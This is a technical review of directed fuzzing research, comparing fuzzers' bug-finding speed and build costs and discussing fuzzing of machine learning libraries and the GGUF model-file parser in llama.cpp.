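Several of the losses hardly matter either. On one libpng bug the times were 30 and 27 seconds, and the slightly longer build accounts for the difference. Only two losses were large. The rebuilt AFLGo took 2.5 hours instead of 25 minutes on a libsndfile bug, and 8.5 hours instead of 5.3 on an OpenSSL bug. Geretto and colleagues think that AFLGo's distance rule steered the fuzzer the wrong way in these two cases.

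Some apparent gains fell just short of statistical significance. The rebuilt AFLGo found another OpenSSL bug in 2.1 hours, compared with 9.9 for LibAFL (p = 0.051), and triggered one SQLite bug in 7 of 16 runs, compared with 2 for LibAFL (p = 0.086). More runs might have shown whether these gains were real. Zhang and Zhang cite *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers: Are We Heading in the Right Direction?*, a separate 2024 study by the developers of DAFL, as showing that such trials need at least 40 runs. Geretto and colleagues report that the study's findings on counting build time and handling timeouts agree with their own.

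### Build time on large programs

A directed fuzzer usually needs a new build for every new target, so the build is part of the time it takes to find a bug. Geretto and colleagues identified six directed fuzzers whose analysis adds a lot to the build, and only two of the six papers tried to measure the cost. Their own build times vary enormously:

| Program | LibAFL | Rebuilt AFLGo | Rebuilt Hawkeye | Rebuilt DAFL | Beacon |
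|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng | 17–19 s | 19–20 s | 22–24 s | 27–29 s | 1.4–1.8 min |
| SQLite | 37–41 s | 72–75 s | 2.1 h | 9–10 min | 1.5–1.6 h |
| poppler (PDF) | 61–64 s | 78–81 s | 61 min | 14–15 min | 11 h |
| OpenSSL | 14 s | 51–53 s | 2.0–2.1 h | 44–49 min | 35–40 h |
| PHP | 2.4–2.5 min | 5.9–6.0 min | Build failed | 3.4–3.9 h | Build failed |

Beacon's OpenSSL builds took longer than an entire 24-hour trial, and for two of the five OpenSSL bugs the build failed.

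Most of the extra time goes into analysing the whole program at once. The analysis cannot treat source files separately, because a route to the target may cross many of them. It also has to work out where indirect calls lead, and C++ programs tend to contain many of these. The analysis must also fit in memory, and the test machines had 128 GB.

Slow directed builds are a serious problem for a large C++ project that changes every day, since an undirected fuzzer might find the bug before the build finished. PyTorch's build time could well be near the longest in the table. AFLGo's simpler analysis would take much less time, since even on PHP it added only about three and a half minutes.

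Benchmarks made up of small programs can hide this overhead. The compiled programs in MAGMA have a median size of 22.4 MB and a maximum of 77.2 MB, compared with 2.4 MB and 12.8 MB in the benchmark that Kim and colleagues used for DAFL.

Geretto and colleagues conclude that the heavier techniques work but don't save enough time on large projects to make up for their longer builds. Build time is only part of the explanation, because even without it the rebuilt Hawkeye would have lost on 7 pairs and won on 3, and the rebuilt DAFL would have lost on 8 and won on 5. Faster analysis would help, but the steering also seems to hurt more often than it helps, at least in these versions.

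### Where steering helped

Most of the clear wins were in libsndfile, which takes little more than a minute to build with either of the heavier rebuilt fuzzers. The rebuilt DAFL was significantly faster on three libsndfile bugs and found a fourth in 85 seconds, compared with 8.3 minutes. But it never triggered another libsndfile bug that LibAFL found in 2.3 minutes. A tester who does not yet know the bug has no obvious way to tell whether DAFL will find it faster or miss it.

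The rebuilt Hawkeye had one win on a large program. It found an OpenSSL bug in 5.0 hours, including two hours for the build, while LibAFL took 9.9 hours. Geretto and colleagues note that the bug took long enough to find for steering to make up for the time it added.

Their most interesting case for machine learning code is PDF021, a bug in the C++ library poppler. The rebuilt Hawkeye triggered it in 44% of runs, LibAFL in 12%, and the rebuilt AFLGo in 6%, while the other two fuzzers never triggered it. The researchers attribute Hawkeye's higher rate to indirect calls, which its points-to analysis resolves and AFLGo's call graph misses. Machine learning frameworks also call their operators indirectly, so Hawkeye's advantage might carry over to them.

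But the evidence for that explanation is weak. The percentages amount to 7 runs out of 16 against 2 and 1. Hawkeye's lead is significant against the rebuilt AFLGo (p = 0.042) but not against LibAFL (p = 0.066), which is the comparison that matters when choosing between directed and undirected fuzzing. The rebuilt DAFL used the same points-to analysis and never triggered the bug. Hawkeye also measures distance differently from AFLGo, and the trial did not separate the two effects.

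The paper does not discuss a much larger win for DAFL on PDF018, which is also in poppler. LibAFL succeeded in half of its runs, with a median of 20 hours. The rebuilt DAFL succeeded in every run, with a median of 14 minutes, 87 times faster. Nearly all of the 14 minutes was build time, and the fuzzing took about 20 seconds. The results contain no hazard ratio for this pair, probably because every DAFL run finished before any LibAFL run did, so the counts above also omit this win.

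The result for the poppler bug PDF018 shows that a directed fuzzer can sometimes find in minutes what an undirected one may miss in a day. DAFL's narrower coverage feedback may have kept it on a handful of useful seeds, but that explanation is a guess, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. On two other poppler bugs, DAFL took 3.6 hours to LibAFL's 2.5 minutes and 24 hours to LibAFL's 15 minutes.

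### What the seven-day filter may hide

MAGMA contains 138 bugs, many of which a given harness cannot reach. To avoid wasting time on those, Geretto and colleagues first ran LibAFL ten times on each harness, for seven days each time. They kept only the bugs that LibAFL reached in at least one run, which left the 40 pairs.

Excluding bugs that LibAFL cannot reach in a week could favour the undirected fuzzer, since steering might be most useful for those bugs. The researchers argue that directed fuzzers only change the order in which a fuzzer explores regions and do not extend what it can explore. An undirected fuzzer with enough time should therefore reach every region that a directed one can, and they consider seven days enough.

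The first part of the defence is reasonable, but the second is doubtful. The main trials lasted one day, so the filter could exclude a bug that a directed fuzzer finds within a day but LibAFL would need more than a week to find. This would require steering to be more than seven times faster, and on PDF018 it was 87 times faster.

The paper's own figures also suggest that the filter removed reachable bugs. For each harness, they give how many bugs MAGMA classifies as reachable and how many LibAFL reached. LibAFL reached fewer on five harnesses, by 12 bugs in total: four in libxml2, three each in poppler and SQLite, and one each in libtiff and OpenSSL. If MAGMA's classification is right, seven days was not enough for LibAFL to reach these bugs.

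It is hard to know whether the missing bugs would have changed the result. The closest evidence comes from the six bugs in the trial that LibAFL triggered in some runs but fewer than half. Across those six, LibAFL succeeded in 22 of 96 runs and the rebuilt AFLGo in 26, with AFLGo doing better on three bugs and worse on three. This gives little reason to expect that AFLGo would have done much better on the missing bugs, but six bugs are too few to rule that out, and the filter may have removed harder bugs than these.

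### Claimed gains of newer directed fuzzers

Developers of newer directed fuzzers report much better results. Bai and Wu tested AFLGopher, which estimates how likely inputs are to take each branch. Zhang and Zhang tested their method, which ranks seeds by a predicted call stack. *HF-DGF* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines control-flow distance with a score for how strongly a seed's path affects the data at the target.

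| Study | Bugs and runs | Speed-up over undirected fuzzers | Speed-up over directed fuzzers | Build or analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and Wu | 20 bugs, 10 runs | Not tested | 4.52 to 5.60 | Five-minute warm-up included; no build times in the evaluation |
| Zhang and Zhang | 41 bugs, 40 runs | About 2.1 over AFL, 2.2 over G²Fuzz | 2.13 to 3.14 | Included |
| Lyu and colleagues | 41 bugs, 20 runs | 5.05 over AFL 2.57b | 2.56 to 73.75 | Measured separately |

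None of these trials gives a usable comparison with LibAFL or AFL++, two widely used modern fuzzers. Lyu and colleagues tried AFL++ but left it out of their comparison because it triggered only one bug and they suspected a configuration problem. Their remaining undirected baseline, AFL version 2.57b, dates from July 2020.

Bai and Wu compared AFLGopher with AFLGo, WindRanger, Beacon, SelectFuzz and a version of AFLGo that handles indirect calls. AFLGopher found all 20 bugs and AFLGo found 11, so AFLGopher appears to improve on older directed fuzzers. AFLGo was faster on five bugs, finding each in under 25 minutes. Like the longer builds in the MAGMA trials, AFLGopher's warm-up is not worth the time on bugs that can be found quickly.

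Zhang and Zhang's trial is the strongest of the three because it used 40 runs per bug and included preparation time. Their fuzzer beat AFL on 26 bugs and lost on 10, and it found 29 bugs in more than half of its runs, compared with 23 for AFL. Their results also support Geretto and colleagues' finding that AFLGo did no better than AFL, the undirected fuzzer it came from. Zhang and Zhang's fuzzer had a larger average speed-up over AFLGo (3.14) than over AFL, and AFLGo found only 22 bugs in more than half of its runs.

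The 41 bugs are public vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2020, so a language model's training data may contain reports of them, including their call stacks. The fuzzer also found ten new vulnerabilities in GNU Binutils, which memorized reports cannot easily explain. However, no undirected fuzzer ran on the same code, so these finds do not show that directing the fuzzer was necessary.

HF-DGF's gains depend heavily on the set-up. It was 2.56 times faster than DAFL with AddressSanitizer on and 20.87 times faster with it off. Each average covers only the bugs for which every fuzzer in that comparison succeeded often enough to have a median. Lyu and colleagues excluded static analysis time from the 24-hour budget. Counting this time would probably not have hurt HF-DGF relative to AFLGo, Beacon and DAFL, whose analysers were slower, but it could have helped AFL, which needs no such analysis.

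Lyu and colleagues tested the same 41 bugs as Zhang and Zhang, so comparing the two trials gives a rough check of how well such measurements repeat. Plain AFL took a median of 157 seconds to trigger CVE-2017-9988 in Lyu and colleagues' trial and 3,473 seconds in Zhang and Zhang's, a 22-fold difference. For CVE-2018-11226, AFL took a median of 72 minutes in Lyu and colleagues' trial but succeeded in only 11 of 40 day-long runs in Zhang and Zhang's. Lyu and colleagues had faster processors (3.8 GHz against 2.25 GHz), but that explains less than a factor of two. Different seeds or build settings may account for the rest. Because results for the same fuzzer and bug can vary this much between laboratories, a reported two- or threefold speed-up is hard to generalize to new software.

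### Reaching library bugs through client programs

All of these trials give the fuzzer a fairly direct route to the buggy code. A model loader inside a larger application can be harder to reach, because the application may check or convert the input first. In *Triggering and Detecting Exploitable Library Vulnerability from the Client* (April 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied this situation for ordinary C and C++ libraries, to find out whether a program that uses a vulnerable library exposes the vulnerability.

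The fuzzer LiveFuzz measures progress in two stages, first towards the client code that calls the library and then towards the vulnerable function. It rates a seed by how far the seed has come along its own route, so that it does not neglect longer routes. As a seed gets closer, LiveFuzz makes smaller changes to it to avoid breaking the conditions the seed already meets.

Zhao and colleagues compared LiveFuzz with directed fuzzers and the undirected AFL++ on 61 cases in which a known library vulnerability is reachable from a real client program. The cases cover 42 vulnerabilities in seven libraries. Each fuzzer had ten 24-hour runs per case and the same seeds, none of which triggered the bugs. At least one fuzzer triggered the vulnerability in 31 cases. Over those 31, LiveFuzz succeeded in 273 of 310 runs, the best version of AFLGo in 228 and AFL++ in 199. Zhao and colleagues report that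 LiveFuzz was on average 5.52 times faster than AFL++ and 4.74 to 7.08 times faster than the directed fuzzers.

This is better evidence for directed fuzzing than the other recent trials offer, because AFL++ is a modern baseline. But AFL++ spent part of its time changing every byte of its inputs in turn, which the researchers say slows it down. LiveFuzz also received extra information from the vulnerability reports, in the form of severity scores and function names. It took only 1.21 times as long without the function names. Removing its rule for smaller mutations made it 2.30 times slower, so a good part of the gain comes from how it changes inputs rather than from which seeds it chooses.

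The average times also need care because they exclude runs that timed out. For one bug, AFLGo succeeded in 3 of 10 runs with an average of 2.3 hours, and LiveFuzz in 8 of 10 with an average of 9.2 hours. AFLGo looks four times faster even though it usually failed. Zhao and colleagues also measured static analysis time separately and treated the analysis as a one-time step. That is fair for a tester who examines one fixed version, but not for a team that rebuilds after every commit.

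AFLGo's lead over AFL++ comes entirely from three client programs, where AFLGo succeeded in 33 runs and AFL++ in none. In the remaining cases AFL++ was slightly ahead, with 199 successes to 195. AFL++ hardly ever reached the vulnerable library code in the three client programs. Directed fuzzing may have been essential for reaching it, which would be a good reason to direct the fuzzer when testing a loader deep inside an application. A set-up problem is also possible, since in one of the three programs AFLGo found over 1,400 paths to the vulnerable code while AFL++ and WindRanger, another directed fuzzer, found none. LiveFuzz leads AFL++ even without these programs, with 233 successful runs to 199.

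## Fuzzing experiments on machine learning libraries

None of the trials above tested a machine learning framework. Researchers have run many other fuzzers on PyTorch, TensorFlow and similar libraries, but these usually call one function at a time directly instead of steering inputs through a larger program towards a target site. Their results still matter for directed fuzzing, because calling a function directly is another way to target specific code.

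A greybox fuzzer produces strings of bytes, but an operator such as convolution expects tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Each operator also has its own rules. TensorFlow's two-dimensional convolution, for example, requires a four-dimensional input and a four-dimensional filter, and the filter has to match the input's number of channels. Random bytes rarely satisfy such rules, so the operator rejects most calls before computing anything. For each function, somebody has to write a harness that turns bytes into acceptable arguments, and PyTorch and TensorFlow each have more than a thousand functions.

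Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, used a language model to write fuzzing harnesses. Their tool, FlashFuzz, gives the model a function's documentation, a C++ template and helper routines for building tensors. It compiles the resulting harness, checks that it calls the right function, and returns any problem to the model for another try. FlashFuzz obtained working harnesses for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow functions. Most of the other harnesses failed to compile or link. FlashFuzz uses libFuzzer as its fuzzer.

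### How FlashFuzz turns bytes into a tensor

The harness reads the fuzzer's bytes in order. In the researchers' PyTorch example, it builds a tensor in four steps:

1. The first byte selects the type of number. FlashFuzz supports 12 types for PyTorch, so the harness takes the byte modulo 12. A byte of 19 gives 7, which stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers.
2. The second byte, modulo 4, gives the number of dimensions. A byte of 10 gives 2.
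3. The next four bytes, read as one integer and taken modulo 16, give the length of the first dimension, and another four give the second. Here the lengths are 3 and 4.
4. The remaining bytes supply the 12 elements, at four bytes each. If the bytes run out, the harness sets the missing elements to 1.

Any string of bytes becomes a tensor, and changing one byte can change the tensor in a useful way. For example, raising the first byte from 19 to 20 makes the elements 8-bit integers, and raising the second from 10 to 11 adds a third dimension. When two arguments must share a value, such as the number of channels in a convolution, the language model writes code that copies it from one to the other.

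The third step limits each dimension to a length of at most 15, so even a four-dimensional tensor has at most 15⁴ = 50,625 elements. A signed 32-bit count overflows only above about 2.1 billion, so FlashFuzz's default harness cannot trigger an overflow like the toy loader's through tensor shape alone. It also misses code that runs only on large tensors. Large numbers can still reach an operator through other arguments if the harness leaves those unrestricted.

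FlashFuzz also limits each input to 128 bytes. In the example, the type and shape use ten bytes, which leaves room for 29 numbers of 32 bits each. A 15-by-15 tensor has 225 elements, so the other 196 would all be 1.

Small tensors keep each call fast and expose some kinds of bug well. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, planted errors in ten numerical routines and tested them with different sizes. Lengths of 1, 3 and 7 exposed the errors in 78% of tests, compared with 64% for lengths of 128, 256 and 512. Two of the errors mishandled the leftover elements at the end of a block, and the large sizes never exposed them. These errors produced wrong results and did not corrupt memory, but a routine that miscounts its leftover elements could also read or write past the end of a tensor. Testers need both very small and very large sizes to find both kinds of bug.

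### Coverage and bugs found

Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with three earlier tools, giving each ten minutes per function. ACETest and PathFinder infer an operator's rules from its C++ code or its behaviour, and TitanFuzz uses a language model to write the test programs. FlashFuzz covered 101% to 213% more branches than these tools across the two libraries. On TensorFlow, however, its lead was marginal over TitanFuzz throughout and over ACETest after the first three minutes.

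Much of the advantage probably comes from speed. On the PyTorch functions that both tools support, TitanFuzz generated about 207,000 inputs and FlashFuzz 244 million, with similar shares of valid ones (61% and 66%). The contribution of coverage feedback is unknown, because the researchers did not test a version without it. They did test removing parts of the language model's prompt, on 100 functions from each library. Without the helper routines, FlashFuzz found none of the 11 crashes that the full version found. Without the documentation, it still found 11 crashes, but many more calls broke the functions' rules. These results show that the quality of the harness matters.

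The researchers then ran FlashFuzz for eight hours per function on the latest versions of both libraries and sent developers 47 bug reports. The developers rejected four, and one was a duplicate, leaving 42 new bugs. They had confirmed 41 of these and fixed 8 when the paper appeared.

### Searching operator parameters with a solver

GPU-Fuzz tries the large sizes that FlashFuzz leaves out. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, describe each operator with equations and use a solver to find parameters that satisfy them. For one dimension of a convolution, the main equation is

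`output = 1 + (input − 1 + 2·padding − spacing·(filter − 1)) / step`

Here input, output and filter are lengths, padding is the amount added at each end of the input, spacing is the distance between the filter's elements, and step is how far the filter moves each time. With padding, spacing and step all equal to 1, an input of 128 and a filter of 5 give an output of 126. Further conditions rule out impossible cases, such as a filter longer than the input.

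By default, a solver tends to return one boundary solution rather than a range of solutions. GPU-Fuzz therefore picks a parameter at random after each solution, forbids its current value and solves again. The bans accumulate, so the solver has to keep finding new combinations. GPU-Fuzz also bans any value that shares a hash (a code computed from the number) with the old one. Li and colleagues say this makes the solutions more varied, but they did not measure the effect separately.

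GPU-Fuzz runs each combination in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a framework from Baidu, under NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which detects memory errors in GPU code. It uses neither coverage feedback nor a target site, so it is neither greybox nor directed. Its main drawback is the time needed to write the equations. Two researchers took about a month to write and cross-check 45 constraints for 13 operators.

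GPU-Fuzz found 13 new bugs. The paper lists seven memory violations, five of them silent, although its conclusion describes most of the 13 bugs as silent memory errors. Three of the other bugs came from integer overflows in size calculations. Developers had confirmed 12 of the 13 and fixed one, an out-of-bounds read caused by an incorrect index in PyTorch's three-dimensional transposed convolution.

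Li and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, which generates whole neural networks, in five four-hour runs on PyTorch. GPU-Fuzz averaged 26 memory errors per run and NNSmith none. GPU-Fuzz found only 13 distinct bugs across three frameworks, so the average probably counts failing tests rather than distinct bugs. Li and colleagues don't say whether they ran NNSmith's tests under Compute Sanitizer. If they didn't, NNSmith would have missed any silent memory errors it triggered.

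Error detection can matter more than guidance in GPU code. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, tested an undirected fuzzer on 14 programs that run partly on NVIDIA GPUs. Its versions found 43 bugs in total, 40 of which developers have fixed. The standard version found 36, compared with 30 without coverage feedback from the GPU and only 9 without GPU sanitizers. Ordinary AddressSanitizer checks only code that runs on the CPU, so a directed fuzzer that relied on it could reach a faulty GPU routine many times without reporting anything.

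### Learning an operator's rules from its source code

ConFL, from 2023, obtained the rules automatically from the argument checks that framework programmers usually write at the start of an operator. For example, one TensorFlow operator, which loads a table from a saved model and rearranges its rows, checks that the list of new row positions is as long as the stated number of rows.

*ConFL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces each argument through the compiled code without running it. When an argument affects a branch that leads to an error message, ConFL records the condition as a rule. It collected 1,519 rules from TensorFlow, translated them into conditions on the Python arguments and generated values to match. It then tried 10,000 inputs on each of 1,266 operators, and about 28% of the calls ran without a parameter error, compared with about 5% for Atheris, which generated inputs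 at random.

ConFL found 84 new vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, all of which received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and seven more in PyTorch and PaddlePaddle. Its rules for valid inputs helped because the bugs were often in code that runs only after a call passes the library's checks. Like directed fuzzing, ConFL tries to reach such code, but it does so by describing valid inputs instead of measuring distance to a target.

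A later tool, DFuzz, uses the checks in the opposite way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Your Fix Is My Exploit* that an input one function rejects may break a similar function that lacks the check. DFuzz uses a language model to read the checks and list the inputs they exclude, then tries those inputs on other functions that take the same types of argument. In a pilot test, the model interpreted 70 of 73 PyTorch checks correctly. DFuzz found 37 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. The same approach could suggest suspicious values for a fuzzer that has already reached its target, when distance-based steering no longer helps.

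### An early form of steering

Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) used the term "steered fuzzing" in *Summoning Demons*, a paper on machine learning security, but they meant something different from directed fuzzing. They wanted to find bugs that make a program give wrong answers. AFL detects only crashes, so they added a branch that crashed the program whenever a chosen result occurred. In one test, they started from a photograph of a person and made OpenCV, a computer vision library, crash if it found no face. They also suppressed crashes in the image parser so that AFL would report only the planted one. AFL needed 10.1 million mutations to trigger it.

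Planting a crash that depends on a program's results lets a fuzzer search for those results by trying to reach a particular line. Adding an overflow check to a loader and targeting the branch where the check fails works in much the same way. However, AFL had no measure of an input's distance from the planted branch. It could detect when an input reached the branch, but it could detect progress toward it only when an input covered new code on the way.

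In 2017, Stevens and colleagues reported seven bugs, one of which they found by reading the source of scikit-learn because AFL did not work with Python. Four were heap corruptions, all in code that reads and prepares input rather than in the learning algorithms. The most serious was in libarchive, which the malware-analysis program Malheur used to read compressed archives. The libarchive maintainers fixed the bug in version 3.2.0.

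### A harness as a way of aiming

A tester who suspects a bug in a particular operator can write a harness that calls it directly, or can run a larger program and use a directed fuzzer to steer inputs towards it. The harness achieves much of what steering is meant to achieve by sending inputs straight to the operator. In the FlashFuzz comparison with TitanFuzz, the average PyTorch function received about 340,000 valid calls in ten minutes. By contrast, nearly all the inputs in Huang and colleagues' AFLGo experiments missed the target line.

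A harness also avoids the indirect calls to operators and the slow analysis of the whole codebase that make frameworks hard for directed fuzzers. Harnesses have also become cheap to write. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), a language model wrote them for functions in ordinary C and C++ libraries at an average cost of about 22 cents per successful harness.

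But the harness can bypass code that protects the function in normal use. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis tested this with cuFuzz on nine small open-source programs. They wrote separate harnesses for 22 GPU routines and also fuzzed the complete programs, with three 24-hour runs for each approach. The separate harnesses found 6 of the 14 known bugs in GPU code and raised 16 false alarms, mostly from invalid arguments that the surrounding program would have blocked. Fuzzing the complete programs found all 14, plus 10 bugs in CPU code, with no false alarms.

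Some bugs also depend on the surrounding program. In one image-processing program, the main code did not check whether GPU memory allocation had succeeded, and a GPU routine later read from an invalid address. A harness that allocates the memory itself would not reproduce this bug. Another program used size fields from an image header without checking them and overflowed a heap block before any GPU routine ran, so a harness that began at the GPU routine would miss the bug. This second bug is similar to what a tester would look for in a model loader. Both bugs have since been fixed.

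This experiment supports fuzzing complete programs rather than isolated routines, but it is not evidence for directed fuzzing, because cuFuzz had no target. The programs were also small enough for an undirected fuzzer to explore. A framework has much more code between its entry point and a given routine, so an undirected fuzzer might spend most of its time elsewhere. A directed fuzzer could be useful in a framework because it would concentrate on the routine while keeping the surrounding checks in place.

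Where a harness enters the library strongly affects how many false alarms it raises. FlashFuzz calls an operator's C++ interface, which retains most of the checks, instead of the GPU routine underneath. TensorFlow does some checks only in Python, so Qin and colleagues reported only crashes they could reproduce through the Python interface. Developers rejected just 4 of their 47 reports. The harnesses for ordinary libraries did worse. In four of those libraries, 512 harnesses exposed six real bugs and raised eight false alarms.

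The natural place to start fuzzing a model loader is the public function that accepts a file. A harness that calls this function puts each input through the same checks an attacker's file would face. Directed fuzzing would then have to help inside the parser, for example by concentrating on one rare field type.

A harness alone probably gives most of the benefit of directed fuzzing when the suspicious code is near the start of a function that is easy to call. It gives less when the code is behind many branches, or when a bug needs several parts of the program to interact. Nobody seems to have measured how much distance guidance adds to a harness on a machine learning framework. A fair test would run the same harness with and without distance guidance on known bugs, and count build time in the comparison.

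### What the crash counts show

Studies of this kind usually report a total number of bugs, only some of which concern memory safety. Some tools mainly find wrong answers. Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, ran the same operations in seven libraries and reported 72 discrepancies, 68 of them different outputs and 4 of them crashes.

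| Study | Bugs or discrepancies | Memory errors | Confirmed by developers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (ConFL, TensorFlow only) | 84 | No count by type | 84 | Not stated |
| Qin and colleagues (FlashFuzz) | 42 | About 9 | 41 | 8 |
| Li and colleagues (GPU-Fuzz) | 13 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Duan and colleagues | 72 | Up to 4, if all the crashes were memory errors | 25 | 23 |

The FlashFuzz figure consists of eight segmentation faults, in which the operating system stops a program for accessing memory it may not use, and one "memory overflow". Some of the segmentation faults may be null pointer errors, which usually only stop the program. The "memory overflow" may be excessive memory use, since the paper discusses one such bug in PyTorch. FlashFuzz's largest group of bugs, 14 in total, consists of differences between CPU and GPU behaviour. However, FlashFuzz checks for crashes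 and such differences, so it could miss an overflow that causes neither.

ConFL's 84 vulnerabilities include out-of-bounds accesses, integer overflows and uses after free, but also null pointer and arithmetic errors. Many of these might not count as security issues under TensorFlow's current policy, which excludes operator bugs that only a crafted model can trigger. Fewer CVE identifiers would therefore not mean that the code had become safer.

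Developers confirm many more bugs than they quickly fix. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) lists 135 reported vulnerabilities in PyTorch and TensorFlow, of which developers had confirmed 76 and fixed 7. Of the 37 bugs that DFuzz found, developers had fixed 8 and reproduced another 19. A confirmed bug is also not necessarily a vulnerability. *The Seeds of the FUTURE Sprout from History* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports 148 bugs in three newer libraries, 10 of which received CVE identifiers.

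The ConFL, FlashFuzz and GPU-Fuzz papers do not count how many of their bugs an untrusted model file could trigger, which is the most important figure for judging the risk of loading one. Reproducing a crash in Python shows that a programmer can cause it by choosing the arguments. An attacker who supplies an ONNX or TFLite file can also choose operators and many of their parameters, so some of these bugs may be reachable from a file. But the loader may reject the values first, or the file format may not be able to express them. An attacker who can only send data to someone else's model has far less control over the arguments.

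Checking this would mean building a model file for each bug and loading it in the usual way. That work would add to the 10 to 30 minutes Qin and colleagues already spent on each potential bug to remove duplicates and reproduce it in Python.

### The missing trial

No one appears to have published a trial of a directed fuzzer on a machine learning framework or model loader. Three searches of arXiv, up to early December 2026, found none. They covered directed fuzzing of PyTorch and TensorFlow, of model file parsers such as those for llama.cpp, ONNX and TensorFlow Lite, and of known TensorFlow vulnerabilities. They did not cover the wider web, and companies may have run such trials without publishing them.

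Developers of directed fuzzers often test them on the same ordinary C programs. *Attention Distance* uses 38 vulnerabilities from the collection that Kim and colleagues assembled for DAFL. *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing* (2024) uses six, in GNU Binutils, libming and libxml2. Reusing old bugs makes results easier to compare, but these benchmarks don't include large C++ codebases, operator registries or GPU code.

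A first trial could use TensorFlow's published vulnerabilities as targets, since each fix shows which lines were wrong. The tester would still need an older version of TensorFlow that builds with a directed fuzzer's analysis, and an undirected fuzzer with an equally good harness for comparison.

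## How far fuzzing gets into a model loader

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects and publishes coverage records, which show how far an undirected fuzzer gets into their code. By April 2026, llama.cpp's model-loading harness had not run any of the GGUF parser. Directed fuzzing could fix this only if the inputs were what kept the harness from reaching the parser.

### The layers of a GGUF file

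ggml's specification lays out a GGUF file as a sequence of parts whose fields have to agree with one another.

| Part | Contents | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Header | A four-byte marker, a version number, a count of tensors and a count of metadata entries | Each count equals the number of entries that follow |
| Metadata | Named values, such as the architecture and the number of layers | Each value has its stated type, and each string or array its stated length |
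| Tensor descriptions | A name, up to four dimensions, an element type and a data position for each tensor | Each position is a multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes by default |
| Tensor data | The weights, with padding between tensors | The data has the size that the dimensions and type imply |

The parser must read the metadata entries in order because the file doesn't list where each one starts. A single wrong length makes it look for every later entry in the wrong place. Suppose a fuzzer replaces the architecture name "llama" with "falcon" but leaves the stated length at five. The parser reads "falco" and takes the "n" as the first byte of the next entry. Each entry begins with the length of its name, so the parser now reads that length from the wrong bytes and will probably reject the file.

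The rules for tensors connect fields that are far apart. One common compressed type stores 32 numbers in 18 bytes, so 96 numbers take 54 bytes, and with alignment the next tensor can start at byte 64. If a mutation changes the type to ordinary 32-bit numbers, the same 96 numbers need 384 bytes and overlap the tensors that follow. The alignment is a metadata value, so changing it can invalidate many positions at once.

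A file can follow the format and still not describe a usable model, because llama.cpp also needs the right metadata for the stated architecture and tensors whose names and shapes match that architecture.

### Getting past the early checks

Halo Forge Labs' *About Crucible* describes Crucible as a fuzzer built specifically for model files and the software that reads them. According to Crucible's *Mutation Engine*, a random bit flip has a 99.99% chance of corrupting the marker, version or counts in a GGUF header. The page gives no data for this, and the figure is far too high for most seeds. Those fields are 24 bytes long in total, so one flip in a 1,000-byte file hits them 2.4% of the time, and ten flips all miss them about 78% of the time. The lengths and positions later in the file are probably a bigger obstacle.

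Good seeds help with both. LLVM recommends starting libFuzzer with a varied mix of valid and invalid inputs. Crucible's *Corpus Management* describes starting with tiny synthetic files, including one with only a header, one for each type of metadata value and one for each of five common tensor types. Small real models of around 100 MB come next. Even these are inefficient seeds for testing the parser. If everything before the weights took up 1 MB, 99% of random byte changes would land in the weights, which the parser hardly interprets.

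A dictionary gives the fuzzer whole words to insert. Crucible's GGUF dictionary has more than 260 entries, including 106 architecture names and over 60 metadata keys. With it, the fuzzer can replace one valid architecture name with another in one step, which random changes would almost never do. If the new name has a different length, the fuzzer still has to correct the length field.

Structure-aware mutation solves this problem by changing fields instead of bytes. Crucible reads a seed into a structure, makes one to three changes, and writes the result back to a file. This lets it lengthen a name and update the stated length together. Metadata and tensor descriptions each get 35% of the changes because the developers found that past vulnerabilities were concentrated there.

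A mutator that repaired every field would never produce the mismatches that cause many memory errors, so another 10% of Crucible's changes deliberately make fields disagree. The tester has to choose which rules the file breaks, so that it passes the early checks and still tests the later ones.

Somebody also has to write and maintain a reader and writer for each format. Even a specialised tool can diverge from the specification. Crucible's seeds, for example, cover 14 metadata value types, but ggml's specification lists only 13.

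Hodován and Kiss (2025) say that structure-aware fuzzers often lack coverage feedback, while coverage-guided fuzzers have difficulty triggering unexpected behaviour beyond the parser. They combined the two approaches by connecting Grammarinator, which generates inputs from a grammar, to libFuzzer. Crucible's mutator also runs inside libFuzzer, replacing the usual byte-level mutations. In *LLAMAFUZZ*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to mutate structured data and reported better results than existing fuzzers on all their benchmarks. Crucible's description of its mutator includes no measured comparison with libFuzzer's built-in mutator, so its advantage on GGUF files is unknown.

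### Where the harness enters the loader

llama.cpp has more than one public function that accepts a model file, so the tester has to choose between them. Crucible's *Specialized Harnesses* lists 37 harnesses, several of which enter the GGUF code at different depths.

| What the harness does | Code it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Parses the file without its weights | Header, metadata and tensor descriptions | Skips the allocation of memory for weights |
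| Parses the file and reads its weights | Memory allocation and checks on data positions | Skips the code for particular architectures |
| Loads the complete model | Choice of architecture and reading of its settings | Needs far more fields to agree |
| Loads the model and runs it | Operators | Slower, and most mutated files fail before this point |

Fuzzing the parser alone is fastest and is probably the best way to find errors in lengths and counts. Fuzzing a full load tests more of what happens to a real user's file. *llama cpp model loading*, a walkthrough of the code, explains that the program looks up the architecture name after parsing and uses it to decide which settings to read next. The fuzzer won't reach most of the code that reads these settings if every seed names the same architecture.

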